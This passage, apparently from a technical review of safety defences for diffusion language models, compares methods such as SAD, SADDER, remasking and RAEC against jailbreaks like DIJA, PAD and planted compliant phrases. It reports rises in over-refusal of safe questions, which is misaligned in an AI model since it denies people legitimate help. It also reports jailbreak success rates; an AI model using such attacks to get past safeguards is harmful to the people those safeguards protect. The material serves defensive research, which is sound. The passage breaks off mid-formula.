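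A second judge, Llama Guard 3, partly supports the improvement on LLaDA. With the attacker's text removed from the DIJA replies, it marked 33.7% as unsafe under the selective method, compared with 49.0% under DiffuGuard and 53.3% without a defence. WildGuard, however, rated about 96% of the replies harmful with or without the selective method.

The method also caused fewer new refusals than DiffuGuard's full repair. On the safe questions in XSTest, it raised the refusal rate, as measured by WildGuard, by 9.3 percentage points for LLaDA and 1.0 for Dream, compared with 16.7 and 7.6 for the full repair. Unlike DiffuGuard, it left the models' refusals of the unsafe XSTest questions intact. These results are the clearest signs that a more selective defence can lose less useful content, but the two defences differ in many other ways, including the steering, so the improvement cannot be attributed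 to the choice of tokens alone.

### Risky positions against random ones

A fair test of how a defence chooses tokens would change only the choice and keep the number of remasked tokens the same. Yusuf and colleagues ran such a test within SADDER, their own method, which uses a re-centred version of the score. At each step in the intervention period, one rule remasked the committed token with the highest score, and another remasked every committed token with a positive score. The model then made new predictions from the altered text. As a control, they remasked the same number of tokens at random and left the rest of the method unchanged.

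The table gives the difference in the unsafe share between risk-based and random remasking, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Negative numbers favour risk-based selection. In the last row, SADDER guided all masked positions for the first eight steps, before any remasking began:

| Tokens remasked | LLaDA, RealToxicityPrompts | LLaDA, BeaverTails | Dream, RealToxicityPrompts | Dream, BeaverTails |
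|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | −3.4 (−6.3 to −0.6) | −6.1 (−9.1 to −3.1) | −2.8 (−5.7 to 0.2) | −1.6 (−4.5 to 1.2) |
| All positive scores | −1.7 (−3.5 to 0.1) | 1.9 (−0.6 to 4.6) | −2.2 (−4.5 to 0.2) | 0.2 (−2.1 to 2.5) |
| All positive scores, after eight guided steps | −4.8 (−6.9 to −2.8) | −1.8 (−4.5 to 0.8) | – | – |

Risk-based selection did better in eight of the ten comparisons, but the interval excludes zero in only three, all on LLaDA. The score therefore contains some information about where the harm is, but not much. In all four columns, selecting only the top token gave a larger advantage than selecting every positive token, perhaps because the highest scores are the most reliable.

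Yusuf and colleagues compared remasking risky tokens with random controls only on safety. They give no perplexity for the controls, so we don't know whether choosing risky tokens kept the text more fluent, which is the main reason to choose them.

Remasking itself added little to SADDER. On LLaDA, with eight guided steps and other settings equal, remasking every token with a positive score lowered the share of unsafe outputs on RealToxicityPrompts from 31.2% to 27.2%. On BeaverTails it made almost no difference (24.7% against 24.4%).

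Choosing which tokens to remask has a clearer advantage over remasking at random when the targets are ordinary mistakes. *BackPlay* (2026), a method for correcting errors in diffusion models, uses a learned correctness score for each token to make that choice. On GSM8K it scored 76.72%, against 75.82% for random remasking, when the model wrote one token per step, and 59.51% against 51.10% when it wrote five. It also needed fewer passes at every speed.

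Yao's idealised formula shows why one would expect an advantage. If a defence removes exactly the $N_e$ bad tokens and keeps all $N_c$ good ones, the gain over removing each token with probability $\sigma$ is

$$
Q_{\text{targeted}} - Q_{\text{random}} = \sigma N_c s_+ + (1-\sigma)(-N_e s_-) \ge 0 .
$$

If each harmless token counts as +1 and each harmful token as −1, remasking a random half of the earlier block of 28 harmless and 4 harmful tokens leaves an expected value of 12. Remasking only the harmful tokens leaves 28. Of the 16 points gained, 14 come from keeping harmless tokens. But this calculation assumes perfect detection and that each token contributes separately to the total, which is doubtful for harm.

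### Words that are harmful only together

In the mystery novel example, a review could mention the gardener, the countess and the fact that somebody killed her without giving away the ending, since all three might appear on the back cover. The sentence "The gardener killed the countess" does give it away. No single word in that sentence is the spoiler, and changing "gardener", "killed" or "countess" might remove it.

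*Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026), a paper on video moderation, defines this situation formally. Let $S$ be 1 for harmful content and 0 for harmless content. The harm is distributed if every part $V_i$ is harmless alone but some combination of two or more parts is not:

$$
S(V_i) = 0 \ \text{for all } i, \qquad S(\text{combination of } V_{i_1}, \ldots, V_{i_m}) = 1, \quad m \ge 2 .
$$

Its parts are pieces of a video, such as scenes or speakers, but words can combine in the same way.

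Unlike a list of forbidden words, Lee and Han's score can account for context, because a token's internal state reflects the words around it. "Gardener" could score highly in the spoiler and low in a sentence about roses. But if the state of every token in the spoiler reflects the meaning of the whole sentence, "the" may score highly too, and a threshold low enough to catch the spoiler would remove most of the sentence.

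Researchers who build safety monitors for autoregressive models have struggled to identify which words make a reply harmful. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes two labelling methods that failed a manual check. The first marked tokens whose probability differed greatly between a safety-trained model and an uncensored one. The second had GPT-4o-mini delete words to make the reply harmless, and marked the deleted words. The team settled on a grammatical rule that labels content words as harmful and leaves out function words, such as "the" and "of". In the spoiler, the rule would label "gardener", "killed" and "countess" without identifying which one is responsible for the harm.

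The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) instead labels tokens according to where a text becomes unsafe. For each opening portion of a harmful reply, the developers sampled continuations and had a judge model assess the portion by itself. They labelled the first token at which both tests agreed as unsafe, along with every token after it. This method treats harm as a property of the text so far. A diffusion model has no equivalent point during generation, because it may write the end of a sentence before the beginning.

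Combinations also cause trouble when the model rewrites the remasked words. Suppose that the masks cover the subject and the verb in "The … … the countess", that the subject is "gardener" or "doctor", and that the verb is "killed" or "cured". All four pairs are equally likely, and only "gardener killed" is forbidden. A perfect correction of each position would leave the other three pairs with a probability of one third each, so "gardener" and "killed" would each keep a probability of one third. If the sampler fills both positions in the same pass, it writes the forbidden pair with probability

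$$
\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{9} .
$$

That is lower than the original one in four, but not zero. As with "New Angeles", filling the positions in two passes would avoid the pair entirely.

Yusuf and colleagues prove a related condition for whole texts. Let $g_j$ be the safety of position $j$ in a finished text, from 0 to 1, and let $R_l$ be the product of these values over every position except $l$. Correcting the positions one by one gives the same predictions as requiring all of them to be safe only if, at every position and step,

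$$
\operatorname{Cov}(R_l, x^l \mid x_t) = 0 ,
$$

where $x^l$ is the word at position $l$, $x_t$ is the current draft, and the covariance covers the possible finished texts weighted by $g_l$. In other words, the word at one position must be uncorrelated with the safety of the rest. Real text will often break this condition, since words that form a harmful passage tend to occur together.

If a detector classifies the first block as unsafe, a later version of Lee and Han's defence remasks the entire block and part of the prompt, instead of picking out harmful tokens as it did before.

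## Does correcting predictions at risky positions cost less than deleting tokens?

A defence can also leave committed words alone and change the model's predictions for the positions that are still masked. Yusuf, Jiang and Park took this approach in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (May 2026). Their method, SAD, lowers the probability of words that often appear in a collection of unsafe texts. SADDER, which followed in October, makes the same correction only where the model's internal state looks harmful. In most tests, these corrections reduce fluency much less than deleting tokens does. They also stop less harm, and almost none against some jailbreaks.

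### A push away from unsafe text

SAD adapts a method for image generators and treats the training data as a mixture of safe and unsafe texts. Suppose that, given the current draft, the finished text has a probability $\pi$ of being unsafe. The model's prediction $p$ for a position is then a weighted average of the prediction for safe texts, $p_{\text{safe}}$, and the prediction for unsafe ones, $u$:

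$$
p = (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{safe}} + \pi\,u .
$$

Solving for the safe prediction gives SAD's central formula:

$$
p_{\text{safe}} = p + \beta^*(p-u), \qquad \beta^* = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.
$$

The strength $\beta^*$ is the odds that the text is unsafe, so the correction is weak for a harmless draft and grows as the draft looks more like unsafe text. If $p$, $u$ and $\beta^*$ are exact, the corrected prediction matches that of an ideal model of the safe texts alone.

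For example, suppose that a model has to fill the gap in "She stirred the … into his tea" and knows only three words. The numbers are invented, and $\pi$ is one in six, so $\beta^*$ is 0.2:

| | sugar | honey | arsenic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction, $p$ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average of unsafe texts, $u$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Corrected prediction | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

SAD estimates $u$ by counting which words appear at each position in a set of unsafe reference texts, usually 500 to 1,000. It gives more weight to references that match the words already in the draft. In the first step there is nothing to match, so all references count equally. Larger sets did not help. On MDLM, an earlier masked diffusion model, 1,000 references lowered the share of unsafe outputs by 6.6 percentage points and 5,000 lowered it by 5.0.

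SAD corrects predictions only during roughly the first quarter of the denoising steps. In a masked diffusion model, the correction has to reach a position before the sampler commits a word there. Earlier work on images had also found that such guidance harms quality unless it fades. In their own tests, Yusuf, Jiang and Park found that longer correction windows made the text worse without making it safer, and that windows starting after the first quarter had little effect.

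The method needs no extra passes through the model. With 64 corrected steps out of 256, LLaDA's speed fell by 18%.

### How the approximation loses the guarantee

Calculating $\beta^*$ exactly is infeasible because it would mean comparing the draft with all the safe training data at every step. SAD therefore measures only how well the draft fits the unsafe references and multiplies the result by a constant, $\eta$, that the operator tunes. This measure cannot distinguish a draft that resembles unsafe text from one that resembles text of every kind.

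The exact weights for the references don't work either, because they exclude any reference that differs from the committed words in even one place, and after a few steps no references would remain. SAD instead gives partial weight to references that match imperfectly.

The formula can also produce impossible probabilities once its inputs are estimates. With $\beta = 0.5$ in the example, "arsenic" would get a probability of −0.10. SAD avoids this by working with logarithms, which amounts to

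$$
p_{\text{new}}(v) \propto \frac{p(v)^{1+\beta}}{u(v)^{\beta}} .
$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, this gives 0.64 for "sugar", 0.30 for "honey" and 0.06 for "arsenic". But the theorem does not cover a method with all these changes, and Yusuf, Jiang and Park say that SAD is not a safety certificate. They also give no limit on how far its predictions can differ from the exact ones.

The logarithmic version can be much harsher than the example suggests. At the start, when everything is masked, $\beta$ is close to $\eta$, which was 2 in the main jailbreak tests on the instruction-tuned LLaDA. To avoid dividing by zero, SAD assigns a tiny value of $u$ to words that no reference uses at a position, about one in a billion for a vocabulary of 100,000. Suppose the model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 in position 1 and another word a probability of 0.001, and that one reference in 1,000 begins with "I" but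 none begins with the other word. The formula then makes the other word more than 1,000 times as likely as "I".

In its first steps, SAD may therefore come close to banning every word, even a harmless one, that appears at the same position in any reference, much as DiffuGuard's repair does. This is a calculation from the published formula, and Yusuf, Jiang and Park did not measure how often it happens.

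### What SAD achieved in its first tests

On toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, SAD lowered the share of unsafe continuations from 38.4% to 32.6% on MDLM and from 19.8% to 14.8% on the base version of LLaDA, using references from the same collection. With references from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written hateful statements, LLaDA's share fell only to 17.6%.

Yusuf, Jiang and Park checked harmless text with BERTScore, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a human-written reference. The score barely changed on MDLM, from 0.554 to 0.555. They give no such comparison for LLaDA.

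They also tested SAD on jailbreaks, using requests from WildJailbreak. The table shows attack success rates from the HarmBench classifier:

| Model | Attack | No defence | SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Request as written | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| LLaDA | DIJA | 59.5% | 57.4% |
| LLaDA | PAD | 45.6% | 29.6% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | DIJA | 64.3% | 62.8% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | PAD | 43.6% | 29.0% |
| Dream | DIJA | 61.7% | 54.8% |
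| Dream | PAD | 15.4% | 14.8% |

Only the PAD results on the two LLaDA models show a large improvement. Even this improvement may be slightly overstated, because the table reports whichever configuration had the lowest attack success rate.

One published example shows how SAD and DiffuGuard damage text differently. A DIJA prompt asked Dream for a campaign against hiring disabled people. With DiffuGuard, Dream's reply ended with "StepStep I'm sorry, but I can with." With SAD, the reply was fluent and one of the campaign's aims became raising awareness of stereotypes about disabled people, but another aim still favoured able-bodied candidates. Llama Guard 3 labelled both replies safe, although Yusuf, Jiang and Park consider that label partly wrong for their own method, SAD.

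As a side effect, SAD also made LLaDA refuse far fewer requests. On the WildJailbreak requests as written, its refusal rate fell from 87.4% to 6.6%, while the attack success rate stayed at about 4%. On the plainly harmful requests in AdvBench, refusals fell from 99.6% to 3.5%, and the HarmBench classifier still flagged no successful attacks.

Yusuf, Jiang and Park think that the model began to discuss the topic harmlessly instead of refusing outright. Llama Guard 3's results were less reassuring in some tests. For example, it labelled 6.0% of LLaDA's AdvBench replies unsafe when SAD was combined with the self-reminder, and none with the self-reminder alone. The researchers suspect that the change in style caused the unsafe labels, but say they cannot rule out real harm without human reviewers.

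The near-ban on common words might explain the missing refusals. The references were a LLaMA model's replies to harmful requests, and if even a few of them began with "I", SAD would have pushed LLaDA away from "I'm sorry". Some of LLaDA's replies may also have been blank, which would count as neither refusals nor successful attacks. SAD leaves padding out of the unsafe average, so its formula could favour end tokens. Both explanations are guesses, and the paper doesn't report how often replies were blank, which could test the second.

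### Finding the positions that need correcting

SAD corrects every masked position, including those where the model is about to write something harmless. SADDER, by Yusuf and colleagues, uses the model's internal states to choose among them. Like Lee and Han's defence, it starts from the average state over harmful replies, $\bar h_{\text{harm}}$, and the average over safe ones, $\bar h_{\text{safe}}$. It corrects a position only if its state $h$ is closer to the harmful average:

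$$
\lVert h-\bar h_{\text{harm}}\rVert^2 < \lVert h-\bar h_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2 .
$$

Expanding both sides and cancelling $\lVert h\rVert^2$ gives

$$
2h\cdot(\bar h_{\text{harm}}-\bar h_{\text{safe}}) > \lVert\bar h_{\text{harm}}\rVert^2-\lVert\bar h_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2 .
$$

The right-hand side equals $(\bar h_{\text{harm}}+\bar h_{\text{safe}})\cdot(\bar h_{\text{harm}}-\bar h_{\text{safe}})$. With the midpoint $m = (\bar h_{\text{harm}}+\bar h_{\text{safe}})/2$ and the safety direction $\hat v$, the test becomes

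$$
s = (h-m)\cdot\hat v > 0 .
$$

In the earlier two-number example, the averages were (4, 1) for harmful replies and (1, 5) for refusals, so the midpoint is (2.5, 3). The direction was (0.6, −0.8). A token with state (2, 2) is closer to the harmful average, at a squared distance of 5, than to the refusal average, at 10. Its centred score is 0.5, so SADDER would correct it. Without centring, its score would be −0.4, which might look safe.

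If $a_i$ is 1 for positions with a positive score and 0 for the rest, the correction at position $i$ is

$$
p_i' = p_i + \eta\,\beta\,a_i\,(p_i-u_i).
$$

The internal states come from the same pass as the predictions, so the test adds no passes.

Yusuf and colleagues prove that this correction is exact for a single position if its strength equals the odds that the position is unsafe. A position with a one-in-five chance of being unsafe would need a strength of 0.25, and one with an even chance would need 1. SADDER cannot adjust the strength this way because its test only turns the correction on or off. A version with a gradual switch did no better in tests on two uniform-state models.

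Even exact corrections might not combine into one coherent objective, because safe text is defined separately at each position. They do so only if each word is uncorrelated with the safety of the rest of the text, which will often not be true of real text.

### The trade-off on base models

Yusuf and colleagues compared SAD and SADDER on the same prompts and base models as in their test of selective remasking. Both methods used 32 passes, as many as the undefended models:

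| Model and unsafe prompts | Defence | Unsafe | Perplexity, unsafe prompts | Perplexity, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, RealToxicityPrompts | None | 38.6% | 21.1 | 17.5 |
| | SAD | 32.4% | 29.3 | 30.0 |
| | SADDER | 29.4% | 42.1 | 18.4 |
| LLaDA, BeaverTails | None | 38.6% | 20.6 | 17.5 |
| | SAD | 27.1% | 35.1 | 47.1 |
| | SADDER | 29.9% | 34.6 | 27.8 |
| Dream, RealToxicityPrompts | None | 46.8% | 18.3 | 15.5 |
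| | SAD | 33.4% | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| | SADDER | 35.9% | 29.1 | 18.1 |
| Dream, BeaverTails | None | 38.7% | 12.7 | 15.5 |
| | SAD | 22.7% | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| | SADDER | 34.1% | 19.3 | 20.0 |

SADDER looks best on LLaDA with RealToxicityPrompts, where it was safer than SAD and barely reduced the fluency of harmless text. Text generated from unsafe prompts became less fluent, with perplexity doubling to 42.1. It was still far more fluent than the output of selective remasking, which left fewer unsafe outputs.

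In the other three comparisons, SAD had a lower share of unsafe outputs, while SADDER produced more fluent harmless text. The safety gap was largest on Dream with BeaverTails, at 11.4 percentage points. The other two gaps were under three points and could be due to chance.

The favourable LLaDA result also compares two quite different settings. Yusuf and colleagues tuned each method separately for safety, which gave SAD a strength of 3,000 for 8 steps and SADDER a strength of 100 for 16 steps. SADDER's lower strength may explain much of the improvement on harmless text. The other three comparisons used the same strength and number of steps for both methods, so they better show the effect of choosing positions. They suggest that correcting fewer positions preserves fluency but gives up some safety.

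There is some evidence that the choice itself helped on LLaDA. When Yusuf and colleagues ran SAD with SADDER's weaker settings on RealToxicityPrompts, its share of unsafe outputs was 4.1 points higher than SADDER's. They also compared SADDER with a version that corrected the same number of positions at random. Negative numbers favour SADDER, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails |
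|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | −3.3 (−5.4 to −1.3) | −0.7 (−3.9 to 2.4) |
| Dream | −2.7 (−5.5 to 0.1) | 3.4 (0.8 to 5.9) |

The midpoint test did clearly better than random choice in one of four cases and clearly worse in another. As with remasking, there are no perplexity figures for the random versions, so SADDER's better fluency may come from making fewer corrections, regardless of where it makes them.

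Results on uniform-state models were also mixed. On Duo, at the highest strength, SAD lowered the unsafe share from 51.3% to 41.1%, and SADDER lowered it to 43.6%. SAD was also safer at every other strength, but SADDER kept harmless text closer to the human-written references. On UDLM, SADDER was slightly better on both safety and closeness to the references. It lowered the unsafe share from 68.5% to 45.9%, compared with 47.4% for SAD at its best.

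### Jailbreaks and refusals

Against jailbreaks, neither method did much in the October tests. Yusuf and colleagues also tried a warm-up version of SADDER, which corrects every masked position at first and only the risky ones later. These are the attack success rates from the HarmBench classifier:

| Model and attack | No defence | SAD | SADDER | SADDER with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, DIJA | 78.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 78.3% |
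| LLaDA, PAD | 58.7% | 63.3% | 57.7% | 57.0% |
| Dream, DIJA | 82.0% | 85.3% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Dream, PAD | 51.7% | 52.7% | 52.7% | 42.7% |

The replies stayed fluent, with perplexities below 14, whereas DiffuGuard's full repair had pushed perplexity into the hundreds. The warm-up version made the only clear gain, nine points against PAD on Dream. The improvement there was also nine points when scored with Llama Guard 3, but when scored with WildGuard the harmful share rose from 66% to 69%.

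SAD's earlier success against PAD did not recur. In the May tests on HarmBench requests, SAD cut PAD's success rate on LLaDA from 40.5% to 30.0%. In October, the rate rose from 58.7% to 63.3% with SAD, although it varied a lot between runs. The two sets of tests used different numbers of steps, sampling temperatures and references. The May references were replies to HarmBench's own harmful requests, which may have made them unusually close to the replies that SAD had to prevent. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because SAD did even better against PAD on WildJailbreak in May.

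On the XSTest questions, the corrections had a larger effect. WildGuard judged these replies from Dream:

| Defence | Safe questions refused | Safe questions with no valid label, of 750 | Harmful replies to unsafe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 121 | 0.0% |
| SAD | 58.0% | 131 | 0.0% |
| SADDER | 41.1% | 188 | 0.0% |
| SADDER with warm-up | 17.9% | 41 | 6.9% |

The refusal rates again leave out the unlabelled and probably blank replies, so SADDER seems to have reduced refusals while increasing blank replies. If both count as failures to answer, undefended Dream answered about 37% of the safe questions, SADDER 44% and the warm-up version 78%. WildGuard detected no refusal in the replies counted as answers, but some of them may still have been useless.

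The warm-up version's improvement on Dream came with some harmful replies to the unsafe questions. On LLaDA, it reduced refusals of safe questions only from 20.7% to 16.3%, but harmful replies did not increase.

The LLaDA results also help explain the collapse in refusals that SAD caused in May. The warm-up version cut LLaDA's refusals of unsafe questions from 93.7% to 53.5% when they were counted by searching for stock openings, but only from 97.9% to 97.5% when WildGuard classified the whole reply. The model was evidently still refusing, but with different wording. The May refusal rates also came from a search for set phrases, so the drop may overstate how often LLaDA stopped refusing.

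### Choosing among complete drafts

Keeping the best of several finished drafts, the simpler approach that Yusuf and colleagues also tried, causes no broken text of its own, because every candidate is ordinary output. The drawback is that the cost grows with the number of drafts. These are the results for LLaDA on RealToxicityPrompts:

| Method | Passes | Unsafe | Perplexity, unsafe prompts | Perplexity, harmless prompts |
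|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32 | 38.6% | 21.1 | 17.5 |
| SADDER | 32 | 29.4% | 42.1 | 18.4 |
| Selective remasking | 62 | 22.4% | 225 | 21.6 |
| Best of two | 64 | 30.6% | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| SADDER, best of two | 64 | 26.7% | 28.8 | not measured |
| Best of four | 128 | 24.7% | 20.5 | 18.7 |
| Best of eight | 256 | 19.0% | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| Particle steering, eight drafts | 256 | 20.6% | 21.3 | 18.2 |

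Using two drafts was about as safe as SADDER, with half the perplexity on unsafe prompts. This is a strong argument for the simpler method if an operator can run twice the computation. Beating selective remasking on safety took eight drafts, but the text stayed fluent throughout.

The gains shrink as the number of drafts grows. If each draft had an independent 38.6% chance of being unsafe and the safety model always chose correctly, the best of two would be unsafe 15% of the time and the best of eight about 0.05% of the time. The actual figures are much higher, probably because some prompts lead to unsafe text in nearly every draft and the safety model makes mistakes. On UDLM, choosing among eight drafts didn't reduce the unsafe share, which was 69.7%, compared with 68.5% for a single draft.

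Jailbreaks that plant text in the reply could cause the same problem. PAD puts the same "Step 1:" and "Step 2:" in every draft, so all eight may be harmful. Yusuf, Jiang and Park raise this objection to choosing among finished replies, but neither paper tests it.

To use the computation better, particle steering develops several drafts together and, every few steps during generation, copies those that the safety model rates highly and drops the others. On LLaDA and Dream it was no safer than picking the best of eight finished drafts. With BeaverTails on LLaDA it was clearly worse, at 28.2% unsafe against 18.6%. Yusuf, Jiang and Park found the opposite in a small test on MDLM with 100 prompts, where particle steering had 32% unsafe outputs and picking the best finished draft had 38%. SAD reached 33% in that test and took 18 minutes, while particle steering took 8.7 hours.

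### Setting a limit on toxicity

Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, change the predictions only as much as a fixed limit requires. A toxicity model scores the whole draft. If the score is above the limit, their method looks for the closest set of predictions that brings it below. In symbols, with $x'$ for the model's predictions and $y$ for the corrected ones, it solves

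$$
\min_y D_{\text{KL}}(x'\,\Vert\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{toxicity}(\text{most likely text under } y) < \tau ,
$$

where $\tau$ is the limit and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Suppose the model gives "sugar" a probability of 0.3, "honey" 0.2 and "arsenic" 0.5, and only "arsenic" would break the limit. The closest acceptable prediction lowers "arsenic" to 0.4 and raises "sugar" to just above it, leaving "honey" at 0.2. "Arsenic" remains almost as likely as "sugar", but a sampler that picks the most likely word now picks "sugar".

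For real text there is no such simple solution, so the method searches for one in small steps. It adds a penalty for any excess over the limit, $\Delta = \max(0, \text{toxicity}-\tau)$, and adjusts the predictions to minimise

$$
D_{\text{KL}}(x'\,\Vert\,y) + \lambda\,\Delta + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\Delta^2 ,
$$

raising $\lambda$ and $\mu$ as the search goes on. Text already below the limit has $\Delta = 0$, so the method leaves it unchanged. Harmless answers should then lose nothing, provided that the toxicity model recognises them as harmless.

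This method scores the whole text, so it can in principle catch words that are harmful only in combination. SAD and SADDER cannot do this because they correct each position separately.

Cardei and colleagues report that no output in their tests exceeded the toxicity limit. That limit applies to the score from a toxicity model, which can be wrong, and a search designed to lower the score might also find toxic text that scores low.

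The mathematical guarantee is narrower than the test results. It applies only if the acceptable predictions form a convex set, which means that the average of any two acceptable predictions is also acceptable. Harmful combinations of words break this condition. Suppose again that only "gardener killed" is forbidden. One prediction gives "gardener" a probability of 1.0 as the first word, and "cured" 0.6 and "killed" 0.4 as the second. Another gives "doctor" 0.6 and "gardener" 0.4 as the first word, and "killed" 1.0 as the second. Their most likely texts, "gardener cured" and "doctor killed", are both acceptable. But the average of the two predictions gives "gardener" 0.7 and "killed" 0.7, so its most likely text is "gardener killed", which is forbidden.

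## Does acting early, and only when a detector fires, protect ordinary answers?

A defence that does not run on most harmless requests leaves most harmless answers intact, however much damage it does when it runs. Lee and Han rebuilt their method around this idea in October 2026. The May version scored and removed individual tokens, while the October version checks the reply once, a quarter of the way through, and rewrites it only if the check finds harm. In their tests, most scores on harmless questions barely changed, although LLaDA lost 9.5 points on GSM8K.

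The check comes early because the first few tokens a model commits strongly influence whether its reply is safe. Two other teams measured this influence directly.

### How much the first tokens matter

Li and colleagues forced the first word of LLaDA's replies to jailbreaks to be "Sorry", which lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 24.3 percentage points. They then varied when they inserted the word, from step 1 to step 32 of a 64-step generation, always in the first position. Earlier insertions lowered the ASR more. The difference between inserting the word early and inserting it midway was about 22.6 points, so the later insertion seems to have achieved very little.

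That experiment varied when the model received the word but not where. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang and colleagues did the reverse. Before the first denoising step, they planted a phrase at one of five places in a 128-token reply. The phrase was either a refusal ("I'm sorry, I can't help you.") or the start of a compliant answer ("Sure, here are the following steps:"). The table shows the ASR on StrongREJECT's plainly harmful requests for the first and last of the five places:

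| Model | Nothing planted | Refusal at position 1 | Refusal at position 96 | Compliance at position 1 | Compliance at position 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, instruction-tuned | 1.29% | 0.32% | 1.92% | 93.93% | 29.71% |
| LLaDA, base | 86.26% | 7.67% | 41.85% | 94.57% | 88.82% |
| Dream, instruction-tuned | 1.92% | 0.00% | 1.92% | 74.12% | 5.11% |
| Dream, base | 66.45% | 10.86% | 60.38% | 93.29% | 70.29% |

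A refusal placed three quarters of the way through the reply still more than halved the base LLaDA's ASR, so tokens set early in decoding can affect safety even when they appear late in the text. But the start of the reply matters more, especially on Dream, where the compliant phrase raised the ASR to 74.12% at position 1 and only to 5.11% at position 96. Dream began as a left-to-right model, which may explain why it depends so heavily on its opening words.

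Some of the drop on the base models may come from the judge. Llama Guard 3 classifies the complete reply, including the planted phrase, so an apology in the middle of harmful text could change its verdict.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues used only the model's own predictions. At one chosen step, they looked for a masked position where "sorry" or "can't" was the top candidate and committed that word immediately. On the base models, this lowered the ASR when done in the first few steps but had little effect after step 8. On the instruction-tuned models, most of the benefit was gone by steps 16 to 32.

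### Keeping a refusal before it fades

Refusal words are usually among the model's candidates even when the final reply is harmful. Wang and colleagues tracked the first 16 positions of each reply and found a refusal word as the top candidate at some point in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies and 96% of Dream's. The sampler committed a refusal word in only 4.1% and 2.0% of these unsafe replies, respectively, compared with at least 98% of the safe replies. In LLaDA, the refusal signal lasted about 7 steps on average in unsafe replies and 21 in safe ones.

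Their defence, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC), commits such a word before it disappears. Where DiffuGuard and selective remasking delete suspect tokens, RAEC adds a safe one and deletes nothing. It watches the first eight positions during the first eight steps. At each masked position, it adds up the probabilities of a list of refusal words to get $m_{\text{ref}}$, and does the same for compliance words such as "sure" and "step" to get $m_{\text{comp}}$. It then checks whether

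$$
m_{\text{ref}} \ge \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad m_{\text{ref}} \ge m_{\text{comp}} + \delta .
$$

At least one refusal word must also be among the ten most likely candidates. If all these conditions hold for three steps in a row, RAEC commits the most likely refusal word at that position. It does this at most twice per reply.

The threshold $\tau$ is about 0.6% on LLaDA and 0.2% on Dream, and the margin $\delta$ is 0.1 percentage points. Here is an invented example for one position on LLaDA, assuming that "sorry" is among the top ten throughout:

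| Step | Refusal words | Compliance words | Steps in a row that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1 |
| 3 | 3.1% | 1.8% | 2 |
| 4 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3 |

RAEC commits "sorry" at step 4, although the refusal words have a combined probability of only 2.7%. The model then has to write the rest of the reply around that word.

The first six rows below give ASRs from Llama Guard 3. The last two give accuracy on GSM8K and on AG News, a test of sorting news stories by topic:

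| Test | LLaDA | LLaDA with RAEC | Dream | Dream with RAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.28% | 1.60% | 1.92% | 0.00% |
| JailbreakBench | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.00% | 0.00% |
| HarmBench | 28.75% | 23.25% | 10.00% | 5.25% |
| StrongREJECT with DIJA | 8.63% | 6.71% | 3.83% | 0.96% |
| JailbreakBench with DIJA | 8.00% | 6.00% | 5.00% | 3.00% |
| HarmBench with DIJA | 40.50% | 34.00% | 26.50% | 12.75% |
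| GSM8K accuracy | 54.66% | 54.44% | 29.34% | 29.10% |
| AG News accuracy | 82.30% | 82.20% | 87.80% | 87.30% |

ASR fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons. It rose for LLaDA on StrongREJECT, from 1.28% to 1.60%, but that is five harmful replies instead of four out of 313 requests, which could easily be chance. Accuracy fell by at most half a point. RAEC also lowered ASR on LLaDA from 48% to 36% under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewording the request.

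The DIJA attack was unexpectedly weak in these tests. It succeeded against undefended LLaDA on only 8% of the JailbreakBench requests, while Lee and Han measured 85.5% for the same attack, model and benchmark. A lenient judge cannot explain the gap, because two human reviewers put the figure at 12% and 14%. RAEC has therefore not been tested against DIJA at the strength that other teams report.

The ablations are also noisy. One narrowed RAEC's window to the first two steps and left the other settings unchanged. RAEC needs three passing steps in a row, so by the published rule it could never act, and the ASR should have matched the 8% of undefended decoding. The reported ASR was 5%. A three-point difference on these 100 requests therefore means little, and the improvement in the main results is only two points, from 8% to 6%. The HarmBench results are more convincing because the ASR on Dream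 under DIJA fell by more than half.

For ordinary users, the biggest gap in the evidence is over-refusal. RAEC makes refusals more likely, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on harmless questions that look dangerous. They set the threshold so that refusal words would rarely exceed it on programming prompts, which are unlikely to trigger refusals anyway. The list of refusal words for LLaDA also includes "but", "information" and "provide", which are all common in helpful answers.

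### The October revision

Lee and Han combine steering that varies in strength with a detector that runs once. The steering in the May version followed the same rule for every request. The revision adds a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength at each step. If $\bar h_t$ is the average internal state over the tokens committed so far, the gate is

$$
g_t = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\bar h_t \cdot v_{\text{gate}} - \tau}{\delta},\; 0,\; 1\right),
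$$

where clip replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. In the first step, when the reply has no tokens, the average covers the masked positions instead. The method then shifts the state at every masked position $j$ along a second direction:

$$
h_j \leftarrow h_j + g_t\,\alpha\, r\, v_{\text{steer}} .
$$

Here $\alpha$ is a strength that the operator sets, and $r$ is a scale factor for the layer.

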